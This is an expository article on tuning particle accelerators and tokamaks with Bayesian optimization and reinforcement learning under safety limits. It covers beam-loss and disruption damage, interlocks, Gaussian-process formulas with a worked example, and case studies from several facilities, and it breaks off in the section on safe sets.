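# Safe optimization with learned controllers on particle accelerators and fusion devices

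## What has to be tuned, and what can be damaged

Particle accelerators and tokamaks are large research machines that need adjusting while they run. An accelerator brings a beam of charged particles, usually electrons or protons, to high energy and delivers it to an experiment. A tokamak holds a plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms have split into ions and electrons) inside a ring-shaped magnetic field, with the aim of making nuclei fuse and release energy. Both have many settings whose best values shift from day to day, and some wrong values stop the machine or break part of it. Operators and fixed control rules have done most of the adjusting so far. Researchers now also use algorithms that learn from data for some of this work, but these algorithms have to try different settings, and some settings are unsafe to try.

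### The settings, and why design values are not enough

In an accelerator, oscillating electric fields inside metal cavities push the particles forward. Dipole magnets bend the beam's path, quadrupole magnets focus it roughly as a lens focuses light, and collimators, which are movable blocks close to the beam, scrape off stray particles. Operators adjust the magnet currents, the strength and timing of the cavity fields, and the positions of the collimators. These are all actuators, meaning things a controller can adjust.

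SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, accelerates electrons and sends them through undulators, which are long rows of permanent magnets with alternating poles. The magnets shake the electrons from side to side, which makes them emit X-rays. About a hundred parameters can strongly affect the beam, according to *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022). Visiting scientists ask for different X-ray energies or pulse lengths, and each request typically requires retuning.

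In a tokamak, coils around the vessel produce part of the magnetic field, and a current through the plasma, often about a million amperes, produces the rest. The machine runs in pulses, each called a discharge or shot, which last from start-up to shutdown. The coil currents set the plasma's position and shape, gas valves set its density, and microwaves and beams of fast neutral atoms heat it. A set of real-time computers, the plasma control system, reads the sensors and controls these actuators throughout the shot.

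Operators can't calculate an accelerator's settings once and leave them alone, because the real machine has alignment and field errors that the idealised design leaves out, and some of those errors change with time. Kirschner and colleagues add that simulations are usually too inaccurate to find the settings offline. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2024) lists other difficulties. Temperature and humidity change over the day and the seasons. The photocathode, the surface that releases the electrons, slowly loses efficiency. Magnets show hysteresis, so their field depends on past currents as well as the present one, and restoring yesterday's current may not restore yesterday's field. Moving parts have backlash, a little slack when they change direction. The measurements are also noisy, and nobody has identified every source of drift.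 Tokamak models have similar faults and one of their own: the plasma's current, shape and temperature change within a single shot, so a model that fits one phase may fit the next badly.

### Tuning and feedback control

"Control" refers to two different jobs on these machines. One is tuning, in which an operator or an algorithm picks a setting, applies it, waits for the machine to settle, averages some noisy measurements and picks another. Each trial takes seconds to minutes, which leaves time to check a proposed setting before it reaches the hardware and usually time to go back if the result looks bad.

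In feedback control, the controller reads the sensors and sends new commands every millisecond or faster, because the thing under control will not stay where it is. The plasma's vertical position is the clearest example. Tokamak designers stretch the plasma vertically, since an elongated plasma holds its heat better. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, explain the price. The field that stretches the plasma has a negative decay index,

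n = −(R / B_z) × (∂B_z / ∂R) < 0,

where B_z is the vertical magnetic field and R the distance from the machine's central axis. In such a field any vertical displacement grows exponentially unless a coil pushes back. No operator can review the commands one at a time, so whatever keeps them safe has to be in the controller already, or in fixed limits around it.

Some processes in a tokamak are slower. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), which describes a control framework for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, gives timescales on the order of a millisecond for vertical displacements and over a hundred milliseconds for control of the plasma's internal profiles (how temperature or current varies from centre to edge). Actuator response times also differ. Gas valves act on the plasma in about 1 millisecond, heating beams in about 10, and microwave steering mirrors in about 100.

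The two jobs can also interfere with each other. Accelerators have fast feedback loops that hold the beam steady during tuning. Kirschner and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues warn that these loops may not keep up with an abrupt change of setting. A tuning algorithm may therefore have to take small steps even when the best setting is probably far away.

This work uses three learned methods. One is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. The model, most often a Gaussian process, predicts the result at an untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, so the search can favour settings that look good or settings where the prediction is uncertain.

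Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a reward, a numerical score of how well the machine is performing. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into commands.

A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a machine or a slow simulation. Engineers train policies on it or run it during a shot to estimate a quantity that the full physics code would take too long to calculate.

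### What a lost beam does

Beam loss occurs when particles leave the beam and strike the machine. Some loss is unavoidable, because particles collide with leftover gas in the vacuum pipe or drift out to the edge of the beam, where collimators catch them. Losses become a problem when too many particles leave the beam or when they strike the wrong place.

A single bunch of protons at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can heat the copper it hits by up to 1,000 °C, close to the metal's melting point, according to a simulation in Lerner's (2026) CERN lecture *Beam Loss Consequences*. Some superconducting magnets can warm by only about 2 degrees before they quench, that is, stop superconducting, and a few thousandths of a joule per cubic centimetre is enough to cause this. Particles lost from the beam also make parts of the machine radioactive through nuclear reactions, and maintenance crews may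 have to wait for the radioactivity to decay before they can work nearby.

Undulators are damaged more slowly. Stray electrons demagnetise their permanent magnets, which degrades the X-ray beam. *Permanent magnets including undulators and wigglers* (2011) records losses of up to 10% of the magnetisation at light sources in Grenoble, Chicago and Hamburg. Staff reversed all of these losses by remagnetising the blocks, but that may not work if the radiation has changed the crystal structure. At the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, Wolff-Fabris, Pflüger and colleagues found that a diagnostic undulator had lost more than 3.5% of its field where doses reached 4.4 kilograys. This kind of damage builds up over months from beam losses that may each look tolerable, so an algorithm could contribute to it without setting off an alarm.

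The best-documented accident happened suddenly, on the night of 25 October 2004, while a CERN team was testing the extraction of high-intensity proton beams from the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), the ring that feeds the LHC. A magnet called a septum steers the outgoing beam into a transfer line, and its power supply had been tripping that day. Goddard's *Transfer Line Damage During High Intensity Proton Beam Extraction from the SPS* traces the trips to the beam, which induced electrical signals in the cables of the magnet's temperature sensors. The electronics registered those signals as overheating and cut the current. Staff correctly judged the temperature alarms to be false and disabled them, but the interference had spread to other interlock channels and the trips continued. The team was short of time, so it kept extracting beam while it investigated.

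Before the last extraction the septum's supply tripped once more. Goddard's reconstruction runs as follows:

| Time before extraction | Septum current |
|---|---|
| 13 ms | Supply trips and the current starts to fall |
| 7 ms | 0.5% low; the automatic check still accepts it |
| 3 ms | 2.5% low in the data log |
| 0 ms | About 6% low in simulation; the beam leaves |

The beam went out at the wrong angle and cut a slot about 25 centimetres long in the vacuum chamber of a magnet downstream. Goddard lists the causes as incomplete interlock logic, inadequate tests of the protection system, missing procedures and pressure to deliver the beam. No learned controller was among them.

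Two details matter for anyone who wants to put an algorithm on such a machine. First, the interlock system was working, and its designers knew about the gap of several milliseconds in which it could not catch a failing septum. In *TT40 incident at 23:46 on 25th October 2004*, a set of slides from a month later, Wenninger (2004) estimates that a fault at a random moment in the 28.8-second machine cycle had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of falling into that gap. But the beam was causing the faults, so they clustered around extraction, and the chance rose to between 1% and 10%. Second, a protective action did the damage. The electronics switched off a magnet to save it from overheating, which sent the beam into the wall. CERN afterwards changed the order so that a septum fault first blocks the extraction, then cuts the magnet's current about 10 milliseconds later.

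Accounts of the lost time differ. Wenninger reports about 24 hours of downtime for the SPS, Goddard several days of lost beam time, and Lerner, writing more than twenty years later, weeks. Wenninger and Goddard both dealt with the accident, and they may be counting different things. The delay would have been longer on a superconducting machine, where a damaged element takes several months to repair, according to *Introduction to Machine Protection* (2016).

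Faster protection helps only up to a point. At SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, beam losses have developed within a single turn of the ring, about 10 microseconds. *Sudden Beam Loss* (Ikeda, 2025) reports that a significant share of the beam is gone before the abort system acts. The losses have damaged collimators and quenched magnets. The KEKB Accelerator Review Committee (2025) names a vacuum sealant that had entered the beam pipe as a strong candidate for the cause. It isn't clear that an operator or an optimizer could remove such a hazard by changing the magnet settings.

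### What a disruption does

A disruption is a sudden loss of plasma confinement. The plasma first loses its heat (the thermal quench), and then its electric current collapses (the current quench). Both steps finish within milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as concentrated heat on the inner wall and strong electromagnetic forces on the wall and surrounding structures. The forces arise because the collapse drives currents through metal parts that sit in a strong magnetic field.

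In a vertical displacement event, the control system loses control of the plasma's vertical position and the plasma moves up or down into the wall. This can start a disruption or follow from one. Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026), in *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, expect unmitigated events to be harder on the wall than any other type of disruption. In these events, most of the energy flows along magnetic field lines to narrow strips of the wall, whereas in other disruptions much of it radiates over a large area.

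The same paper describes damage at JET, a large European tokamak in England that ran until 2023. In pulse 84832, the plasma lost vertical stability after dropping out of its high-confinement state. It melted plates at the top of the vessel, and cameras recorded droplets of beryllium coming off. A similar event in pulse 95110 melted nothing. Artola and colleagues attribute the difference to stored energy. The plasma in the damaging pulse held 2.2 megajoules of heat, compared with 0.21 in the other, and about four times as much magnetic energy. They mention no learned controller in their account of either pulse. The comparison also suggests testing new controllers first on low-current plasmas, which cannot do much harm.

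The falling current can do a further kind of damage. It induces a strong electric field around the ring, and this field accelerates some electrons to nearly the speed of light. These runaway electrons can carry a large part of the original current, and when the beam hits the wall they deposit their energy deep in the material instead of on its surface. Ratynskaia, Hoelzl and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks*, collected cases from a dozen or so machines:

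- At Alcator C-Mod in Massachusetts, runaways present since start-up blasted several cubic centimetres of steel, copper and insulation out of diagnostic cables, and normal operation took several days to return.
- At WEST in France, radiation from one impact quenched a superconducting coil.
- At TCV in Switzerland, the plasma escaped control while its current was rising, moved upwards and melted part of a probe.

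Most of the damage covered in the survey hardly interrupted operation. The survey expresses more concern about the next generation of machines, which will have cooling channels behind the wall. Deep damage to the wall could open those channels.

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is the main reason for that worry. Its mitigation system will fire shattered frozen pellets into a failing plasma, and must limit the heat on the wall, the impact of runaways and the forces on the structure all at once, according to *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026). In earlier simulations of full-current fusion plasmas, this kind of mitigation still left more than a million amperes of runaways. The outlook for vertical displacements is better. ITER has replaced beryllium with tungsten in its wall design, and Artola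 and colleagues conclude from three-dimensional simulations that the tungsten wall is resilient to these events. In an earlier, simpler model, however, melting began at about 10 million amperes, two thirds of the planned current.

Xing and colleagues recently reviewed 251 discharges (numbers 15504 to 15755) on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak operated by the Chinese company ENN, and found that 95 of them, or 38%, had disrupted. They attribute 77% of the disruptions, about 73 shots, to vertical displacement events and most of the rest to excess radiation. In normal operation, the vertical position was held by a conventional PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the position error, its running sum and its rate of change. These discharges came before the team's reinforcement-learning shots, which started at number 20150.

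That figure is high. JET reduced its disruption rate from about 15% to below 4% over a decade of improving its scenarios, and the EXL-50U shots included experiments that pushed the machine towards new regimes. Still, the figure is the right sort of baseline for judging a learned controller on EXL-50U. One or two shots without a disruption would be little evidence that the controller helped, since six in ten shots end without one anyway. Ten in a row would have a less than 1% chance of happening by luck, if the shots were independent and as risky as those 251 were on average.

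### Interlocks and the price of a trip

Both kinds of machine rely on a separate machine protection system, rather than on operators or an optimizer, to prevent damage. The system monitors critical signals, and when one crosses its limit, an interlock trips and automatically stops the beam or the action. At the LHC, Lerner explains, ionisation chambers all around the ring measure lost particles and trigger a beam dump when losses exceed preset thresholds. The dump steers the whole beam out of the ring into a block that can absorb it.

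Engineers often set two limits on the same signal. Crossing the lower one, the warning limit, raises an alarm and leaves time to back off. Crossing the higher one, the trip limit, ends the run. Tokamak control systems can respond to predicted disruptions in either way. On J-TEXT, a Chinese tokamak, a neural network predicts disruptions caused by excess density, and the control system closes the gas valve, on average about 40 milliseconds before the predicted disruption. This is a response to a warning, and the discharge may survive. EXL-50U's system acts more like a trip. When the predicted probability of a disruption passes a threshold, it injects a large amount of gas, which ends the discharge to protect the vessel.

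Zhou and colleagues report that, in tests on several hundred discharges, the EXL-50U predictor caught 82.4% of disruptions and raised a false alarm in 16.5% of the cases where no disruption was coming. At those rates, the system would have caught about 78 of the 95 disruptions in the 251 discharges above, missed about 17, and ended about 26 healthy discharges unnecessarily. A lower threshold would catch more disruptions but also end more healthy discharges.

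A trip loses beam time even when it works as intended. After a dump, the LHC typically needs about two hours to get back to colliding beams, which delays every experiment on the ring. When the SPS ran as a proton–antiproton collider in the 1980s, a lost fill meant many hours of collecting new antiprotons. At HIPA, the high-power proton accelerator where Kirschner and colleagues tested their tuning method, a single loss monitor reading above its limit stops the machine. Operators there and elsewhere often don't let any search reach the trip limits, even though the protection system would probably act before anything broke.

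How strictly an algorithm must respect limits depends on the machine. Roussel and colleagues point out that at a low-power facility, occasionally exceeding a loss limit may be worth accepting if the search finishes sooner. With a high-power beam it is not, because even the thin outer halo can damage equipment. Often nobody knows beforehand which combinations of settings will break a limit, so the algorithm has to learn this from measurements on the running machine as it searches.

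## Tuning an accelerator by Bayesian optimization

Operators rarely have more than a few hundred trials for a tuning job, because each one takes beam time away from an experiment. Roussel and colleagues write the total cost of a job as

T = N × (E + D) + I,

where N is the number of trials, E the cost of applying and measuring one setting, D the cost of choosing the next one, and I the cost of preparing the algorithm. Bayesian optimization accepts a larger D, up to a few seconds of computing per choice, to get a smaller N. That is a good trade when a measurement takes half a minute and a bad one when it takes a millisecond, so the method suits tuning better than feedback control.

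### The procedure

The operator first chooses which settings to vary and how far. Every added setting enlarges the space to search, and a wider range may include values that lose the beam. Kato and Mitsuka (2025) warn in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* that at SuperKEKB, the collider with the sudden beam losses, varying the injection settings freely over a wide range can produce enough stray particles to abort the beam.

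The objective is a single number for the search to maximize, such as the current reaching a Faraday cup, a metal cup that collects the beam and measures its charge. At CERN's Low Energy Ion Ring (LEIR), the beam arriving from the ion source and linear accelerator can vary by up to 5% during one optimization run, so a raw reading could rise because more beam arrived rather than because the magnet settings improved. Rodriguez Mateos, Argyropoulos and colleagues, in *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization for Sparse Objectives*, therefore divide the intensity in the ring by the charge delivered to it.

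A few initial trials then provide data to fit the model. A common minimum is 2d + 1 trials for d settings, or 13 trials for six settings and 29 for fourteen.

The Gaussian process fitted to these trials starts from a prior mean m(x), a guess at the objective for every setting x before any measurement, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the objective's values at two settings. After n trials at settings X with readings y, the prediction at an untried setting x is a normal distribution with mean and variance

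μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) [K + σₙ² I]⁻¹ (y − m(X))

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σₙ² I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

K holds the kernel values for every pair of measured settings, k(x, X) holds those between x and each measured setting, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the prior guess at x plus a weighted sum of the differences between each reading and the prior guess at that reading's setting. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks near measured settings. Once the kernel and noise are fixed, the variance depends only on which settings were measured, because the readings do not appear in its formula.

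One common kernel is the radial basis function,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2l²),

where s is the typical size of the objective's variation and l is the lengthscale. The lengthscale measures how far a setting can move before an old reading stops being a useful guide. Two settings one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61, at two lengthscales it is 0.14, and at three 0.01. Roussel and colleagues consider this kernel generally too smooth for real machines and suggest starting with a rougher relative, the Matérn kernel with its smoothness parameter set to 5/2. Most software gives each setting its own lengthscale and fits all of them, along with the noise, to the readings. A long fitted lengthscale means that the objective barely depends on that setting.

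An acquisition rule turns the predictions into a choice. The upper-confidence-bound rule picks the setting with the largest value of

UCB(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where β sets how much an uncertain prediction counts in a setting's favour. Expected improvement uses the best reading so far, f*, and picks the setting with the largest average gain over it:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f* − ξ, 0)] = σ(x) [z Φ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (μ(x) − f* − ξ) / σ(x).

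Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. The margin ξ, which can be zero, plays a similar role to β. The operator or the software applies the chosen setting, measures the result, adds it to the data and refits the model. The loop ends when the objective reaches a target or the trials run out.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator wants to set one steering magnet, between 0 and 5 amperes (A), to maximize the current on a Faraday cup. From experience, the operator expects about 6 nanoamperes (nA) at an arbitrary setting, give or take 2, so m = 6 and s = 2. The lengthscale is 1 A and the noise is 0.2 nA. The first two trials give 5 nA at 1 A and 8 nA at 3 A.

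The measured settings are two lengthscales apart, so their covariance is 4 × exp(−2) = 0.54. Each has a variance of 4, plus 0.04 for noise. The readings differ from the prior mean by −1 and +2. The weights for the two readings therefore solve

4.04 w₁ + 0.54 w₂ = −1

0.54 w₁ + 4.04 w₂ = 2,

which gives w₁ = −0.32 and w₂ = 0.54. A candidate setting of 4 A has a covariance of 0.04 with the first trial and 2.43 with the second, so its predicted current is 6 + 0.04 × (−0.32) + 2.43 × 0.54, or about 7.3 nA. The variance formula gives 2.52, a standard deviation of 1.59 nA. The same arithmetic for three other candidates, with β = 3 and ξ = 0, gives:

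| Setting | Predicted current (nA) | Standard deviation (nA) | UCB | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A | 6.53 | 1.20 | 8.60 | 0.06 |
| 3.5 A | 7.84 | 0.95 | 9.48 | 0.30 |
| 4 A | 7.29 | 1.59 | 10.04 | 0.34 |
| 5 A | 6.29 | 1.98 | 9.72 | 0.21 |

Both rules pick 4 A, although the predicted current is higher at 3.5 A. With β at 0.25, the upper-confidence-bound rule would pick 3.5 A, and with β at 10,000, it would pick 5 A, where the model's prediction is most uncertain.

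Suppose the third trial, at 4 A, gives 8.4 nA. The prediction at 3.5 A rises to 8.44 nA and its standard deviation falls from 0.95 to 0.37 nA. The peak now seems likely to be near 3.5 A. But with β = 3, the rule next sets the magnet to 5 A, the end of its range, because the uncertainty there is still large. If 5 A steered the beam into a collimator, nothing in the procedure so far would stop the trial. Safe-set methods add a check meant to prevent such trials.

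### Giving the optimizer less to do

The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to search over fewer settings. ISAC, a facility at the TRIUMF laboratory in Vancouver, accelerates rare isotopes for experiments, and its operators have to retune it for each new ion and energy. They set two kinds of magnet: quadrupoles, which focus the beam, and steerers, which correct its path. A computer can calculate the best quadrupole settings from physics, but the best steerer settings depend on things nobody has measured well, such as stray fields and how far magnets have shifted as the floor settled.

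*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues, 2026) divides the tuning between a model and Bayesian optimization. The model tracks the beam's size along the machine and calculates the focusing in a few seconds. It solves one short section at a time, and a stretch with 24 independently tunable elements took nine steps. Bayesian optimization then adjusts only the steerers. It uses an algorithm from *Bayesian Optimization for Ion Beam Centroid Correction* (Ghelfi, Katrusiak and colleagues, 2025) that works from live readings without prior training.

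The test section had eight quadrupoles and six steerers. Hassan and colleagues compared the split method with a "fully Bayesian" one that varied all fourteen. They used three beams and ran each method six times per beam, three times with each of the two acquisition rules. Transmission is the share of the beam that gets through.

| Beam | Mean trials, all 14 settings | Mean trials, 6 steerers | Transmission, all 14 | Transmission, 6 steerers |
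|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-16 | 139 | 25 | 80.3% | 94.6% |
| Helium-4 | 174 | 29 | 4.7% | 98.5% |
| Lithium-7 | 120 | 28 | 90.7% | 94.7% |

The split method needed 4 to 6 times fewer trials. The ratio means little for helium, because the fully Bayesian search hardly got any beam through. Runs that stayed below a 1% threshold counted as having used the maximum number of trials, so the figure of 174 mostly reflects that limit. The optimizer needs at least one initial trial that gets some beam to the cup. If every initial reading is close to zero, the model has no slope to guide the search.

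Hysteresis in the quadrupoles is probably part of the explanation, along with the smaller number of dimensions. The split method set the quadrupoles only once, so it could clear the hysteresis with a demagnetising cycle of about 2 minutes. The fully Bayesian search skipped the cycle because running it before each of 139 trials would have added more than four and a half hours. The split method also depends on the model's accuracy. Before the team improved how the model treated the fields at the magnets' edges, the optimizer had to vary some of the quadrupoles as well.

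The ISAC control system enforces a range for each device and a slew-rate limit, which caps how fast a setting may change. The optimizer cannot override either. Before each trial, the software checks the interlocks and the state of the magnets. After a trip, it blocks the beam by inserting a Faraday cup at the ion source. When a magnetic steerer must pass through zero current, the software waits 5 seconds because the supply does not respond while its polarity switch is moving. The optimizer never changes the accelerating cavities, and the user can stop it at any time. Hassan and colleagues don't report how many trials, if any, caused a trip.

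Physics can also enter through the prior mean. In the worked example m was a flat 6 nA, but it could be a simulation or a neural network trained on old data. The Gaussian process then only has to learn where that prediction is wrong. The Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (FRIB) at Michigan State University uses this approach because its experiments are short of beam time. *Prior-mean-assisted Bayesian optimization application on FRIB Front-End tuning* (2022) applied it to the low-energy end of the machine. The team varied two steering magnets and one focusing solenoid and kept the network's other inputs at the machine's current values. The objective combined the beam's position, phase and signal strength at several monitors. The team cared more about finding a good setting quickly than about missing a slightly better one. The paper compares the method with ordinary Bayesian optimization over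 ten trials on a virtual front end, and for the real machine it shows beam positions before and after tuning. *Advanced ML methods for beam tuning at FRIB* (Hwang, Plastun and colleagues, 2025) still presents the method as the group's way of speeding up convergence, and the group published an article on customised Bayesian optimization for FRIB in 2026.

Better evidence on a real beam comes from ATLAS, an ion accelerator at Argonne National Laboratory. Roussel and colleagues' review describes a test there in which physicists tuned five quadrupoles from the same starting point 10 to 20 times, with a flat prior mean and with three neural networks of varying accuracy. A network that tracked the real objective closely beat the flat prior, but one that tracked it poorly could make the search worse. *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024),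 however, finds that imperfect models can still speed up the search. An operator who doesn't know how far the machine has drifted from the training data can't be sure beforehand whether a model will help or hurt.

### Several optimizers in sequence

DIAG0 is a side branch of LCLS-II, the superconducting accelerator that drives an X-ray laser at SLAC in California. A fast kicker diverts part of the beam into it, so physicists can examine the beam while experiments continue on the main line. A person normally has to keep the branch tuned. In *Autonomous operation of the DIAG0 diagnostic line for 6D phase-space monitoring*, Roussel, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) automated this work with a chain of Bayesian optimizers, each with a model suited to its task.

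The first optimizer steers the beam with 14 corrector magnets. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each beam position monitor, rather than a single one to the total position error, which would have to learn how all 14 settings combine. The position at a monitor responds almost linearly to the correctors upstream and not at all to those downstream, so each model soon identifies the magnets that don't affect its monitor. In a simulation with ten runs per method, the separate models reached an acceptable result in far fewer steps than the single model.

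Two more optimizers focus the beam on two screens, using three quadrupoles for one screen and two for the other. Another optimizer sets the timing, or phase, of a cavity that kicks the beam sideways. The deflection varies as a sine wave with phase, so this optimizer's model uses a periodic kernel.

The last task is a measurement in which the optimizer steps a quadrupole through a range of strengths while a screen records the beam's shape. The optimizer uses the upper-confidence-bound rule with β = 10,000, so it tries strengths where the model is uncertain, as in the worked example. One scan of 30 images takes 30 to 45 seconds. Four scans provide enough data for a separate program to reconstruct the particles' positions and momenta in all six dimensions.

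Tuning on DIAG0 must not disturb the main line, where too much radiation would interrupt the beam for everyone. The optimizers therefore work under a constraint on beam loss, but the limit stated in the paper is loose, requiring only that the fraction of charge lost stay below 90%. For the scans, the software multiplies the acquisition score by the predicted probability of meeting limits on beam size and image quality, which makes bad trials rarer but does not rule them out.

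On 25 November 2025 the system ran during nine hours of ordinary user operation and completed 21 six-dimensional measurements in seven runs. The longest run lasted 52 minutes and produced nine measurements. The gaps between runs came mainly from software development and interruptions at the facility. In earlier shifts the team had collected 42 measurements over 6.6 hours, and the longest stretch of autonomous operation was 1 hour 22 minutes. When the beam disappears or an image fit fails, the software retries for a few minutes. If the fault persists, it restores the saved initial settings and restarts the sequence. Some of these interruptions are radiation trips by the machine protection system, and operators often clear them by hand. The system can therefore operate a branch line for about an hour at a time while people still run the accelerator. Roussel, Bhardwaj and colleagues call it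 a preliminary demonstration.

### Noise and drift

Brookhaven National Laboratory has tried the same optimizer on two different problems. *Bayesian Optimization of The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Luminosity via s\* Control* (Gu, Coe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work began in 2023 with the ion source that feeds the laboratory's collider, RHIC. The source's output varied by about 10% from reading to reading. Each trial took about 46 seconds, 14 for the power supplies to settle and the rest to take four readings, which were then averaged. If the variation was independent between readings, averaging four cut it to about 5%.

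The team tuned ten settings on the line out of the source in 70 trials and nine on the line into it in 60. Together the new settings raised the beam intensity by 68 to 71%. Tuning all 19 settings together for another 90 trials added about 7%. At the source, the optimizer mostly saved time, since Gu and colleagues note that an experienced operator can reach a comparable result by hand in one to two weeks, while the optimizer took a few hours of beam time for each stage.

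The collider was harder to tune. The team wanted to raise the luminosity, which measures how fast two beams can produce collisions. Each beam narrows to a waist near the collision point, and the optimizer adjusted the horizontal and vertical waist positions of one beam. Luminosity falls throughout a fill as particles are lost and the beams spread out. In the October 2025 test, Gu and colleagues divided the collision signal by the product of the two beam currents, which corrects for lost particles but not for the spreading.

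In that test, the team first moved the waist half a metre off in both directions, and the optimizer recovered on its first trial. In November they tested whether it could beat the normal setting. They returned to that setting repeatedly, fitted a decay curve to those readings and compared 15 trials with the curve. Thirteen were at or below it. The other two were above it by 0.036 and 0.021 kilohertz, with a standard deviation of 0.078. Gu and colleagues describe these differences as within the noise.

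The test found no measurable gain, and a better search algorithm would probably not have changed that. The detector that benefits most from a well-placed waist records only collisions within 10 centimetres of the centre, but its signal reached the control room several minutes late. The optimizer had to use a different detector, which counts collisions along the whole metre or so of the bunch, and moving the waist hardly changed that count.

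An ordinary Gaussian process gives a reading from an hour ago the same weight as one from a minute ago, and expected improvement may compare new settings with a best value that the machine can no longer reach. Roussel and colleagues advise ignoring drift that is small compared with the noise, since the fitted noise will absorb it. For larger drift, the model can take time as an extra input or, better, the cause of the drift, such as cooling-water temperature. The extra input requires more data at first, and trials must be run several times faster than the machine drifts. Physicists have demonstrated this approach at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago and the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe, and *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026) applies a version to a proton accelerator at Los Alamos. DIAG0 handles drift more simply,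 by rerunning its optimizers whenever a result misses its target.

### Many settings at once

Plain Bayesian optimization gets worse as the number of settings grows. If every setting is scaled to run from 0 to 1, two random points lie about 0.52 apart on average with two settings, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With forty settings, the average is about 2.57 and the standard deviation 0.24, so almost all pairs of points are about equally far apart. At a lengthscale of 0.5, the correlation over that distance is about two in a million. The model then returns its prior mean nearly everywhere, and the acquisition rule has little information for choosing the next point.

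Rodriguez Mateos and colleagues tested remedies at LEIR, starting from an untuned machine and without prior knowledge. They ran five algorithms on two operating cycles, one with 38 settings and a single injection of lead ions, the other with 43 settings and eight injections in succession. These are the injection efficiencies each algorithm reached:

| Algorithm | 38 settings | 43 settings |
|---|---|---|
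| Trust-region Bayesian optimization | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian optimization with longer expected lengthscales | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian optimization that assumes few settings matter | under 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Bayesian optimization in a random low-dimensional projection | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search without a Gaussian process | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The trust-region method fits its model only inside a box around the best configuration found so far. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures. The method reached the operational target in under 100 machine cycles with 38 settings and under 200 with 43. With 38 settings, CMA-ES was ahead for about the first 25 cycles, partly because it skips the initial exploration, but then it stopped improving. The method that assumes only a few settings matter took minutes of computing per step while the machine kept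 cycling, so in real time it did worse than its cycle count suggests.

The extra settings on the longer cycle are mostly separate steering corrections for the eight injections. If any one of them is wrong, its entire pulse is lost. The objective is therefore flat over much of each correction's range, and a search using the random projection, which changes several settings together, can get stuck there.

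In the ISAC comparison, the fully Bayesian search that did so badly with 14 settings was the plain method. Given these results, a trust-region search might have done much better, though it would still have had to deal with hysteresis in the quadrupoles. Twenty-five to thirty trials would be hard to beat in any case.

### Large jumps

Neither acquisition rule accounts for how far the next setting is from the present one, although larger changes take longer on the machine. *AIML Heavy Ion Accelerator*, a set of slides on tuning at FRIB, describes a task in which six corrector magnets must be adjusted in under 10 minutes. The magnets run from −5 to +5 amperes and change by 1 ampere per second, and a position reading takes 2 seconds. If the magnets move together, a trial that crosses the full range takes 12 seconds and one that moves them by 1 ampere takes 3. Ten minutes is enough for 50 full-range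 trials or 200 one-ampere trials, so a search that takes small steps could finish first even if it needs twice as many trials.

Large jumps also make the readings less reliable, because of hysteresis and because the feedback loops may still be adjusting when the measurement starts. The Gaussian process then receives a reading that belongs to a slightly different setting. Kato and Mitsuka's tool at SuperKEKB favours settings close to those already tried, which reduces both problems and makes a trial less likely to abort the beam.

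## Keeping every trial setting within the limits

Favouring nearby settings makes a bad trial less likely, but it does not check a proposed setting against any limit. An algorithm can rule out an unsafe trial only by predicting the losses at a setting before trying it, often from only a few readings.

### Constrained and safe optimization

Let f(x) be the objective at setting x, and write each limit as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where gᵢ(x) is how far a signal, such as a loss monitor's reading, is above its limit. Constrained and safe optimization both search for the setting with the largest f(x) that respects every limit. Constrained optimization requires only the final setting to respect the limits, so a trial that breaks one uses time but also helps locate that limit. In safe optimization, every trial must respect the limits, usually with a stated probability 1 − δ that no trial in the run breaks one.

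The two approaches can choose different trials from the same predictions. The scans on DIAG0 multiply a setting's score by the predicted probability that it meets the limits. Suppose one setting scores 10 with a 60% chance of meeting the limits, and another scores 5 with a 99% chance. The products are 6 and 4.95, so the scan would try the riskier setting. A safe method would exclude that setting however well it scored.

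Some problems fall in between. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a robot that crashes without damage. Each crash only wastes a run, and accepting a few crashes may allow a bolder search that finds a better controller. Exceeding a limit is much less acceptable at HIPA because of its high-power beam.

### From confidence bounds to a safe set

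A Gaussian process can predict a constraint in the same way as it predicts the objective. The algorithm fits a separate model to each signal, which gives a predicted value μᵢ(x) and a standard deviation σᵢ(x), and forms an upper bound:

uᵢ(x) = μᵢ(x) + √β σᵢ(x).

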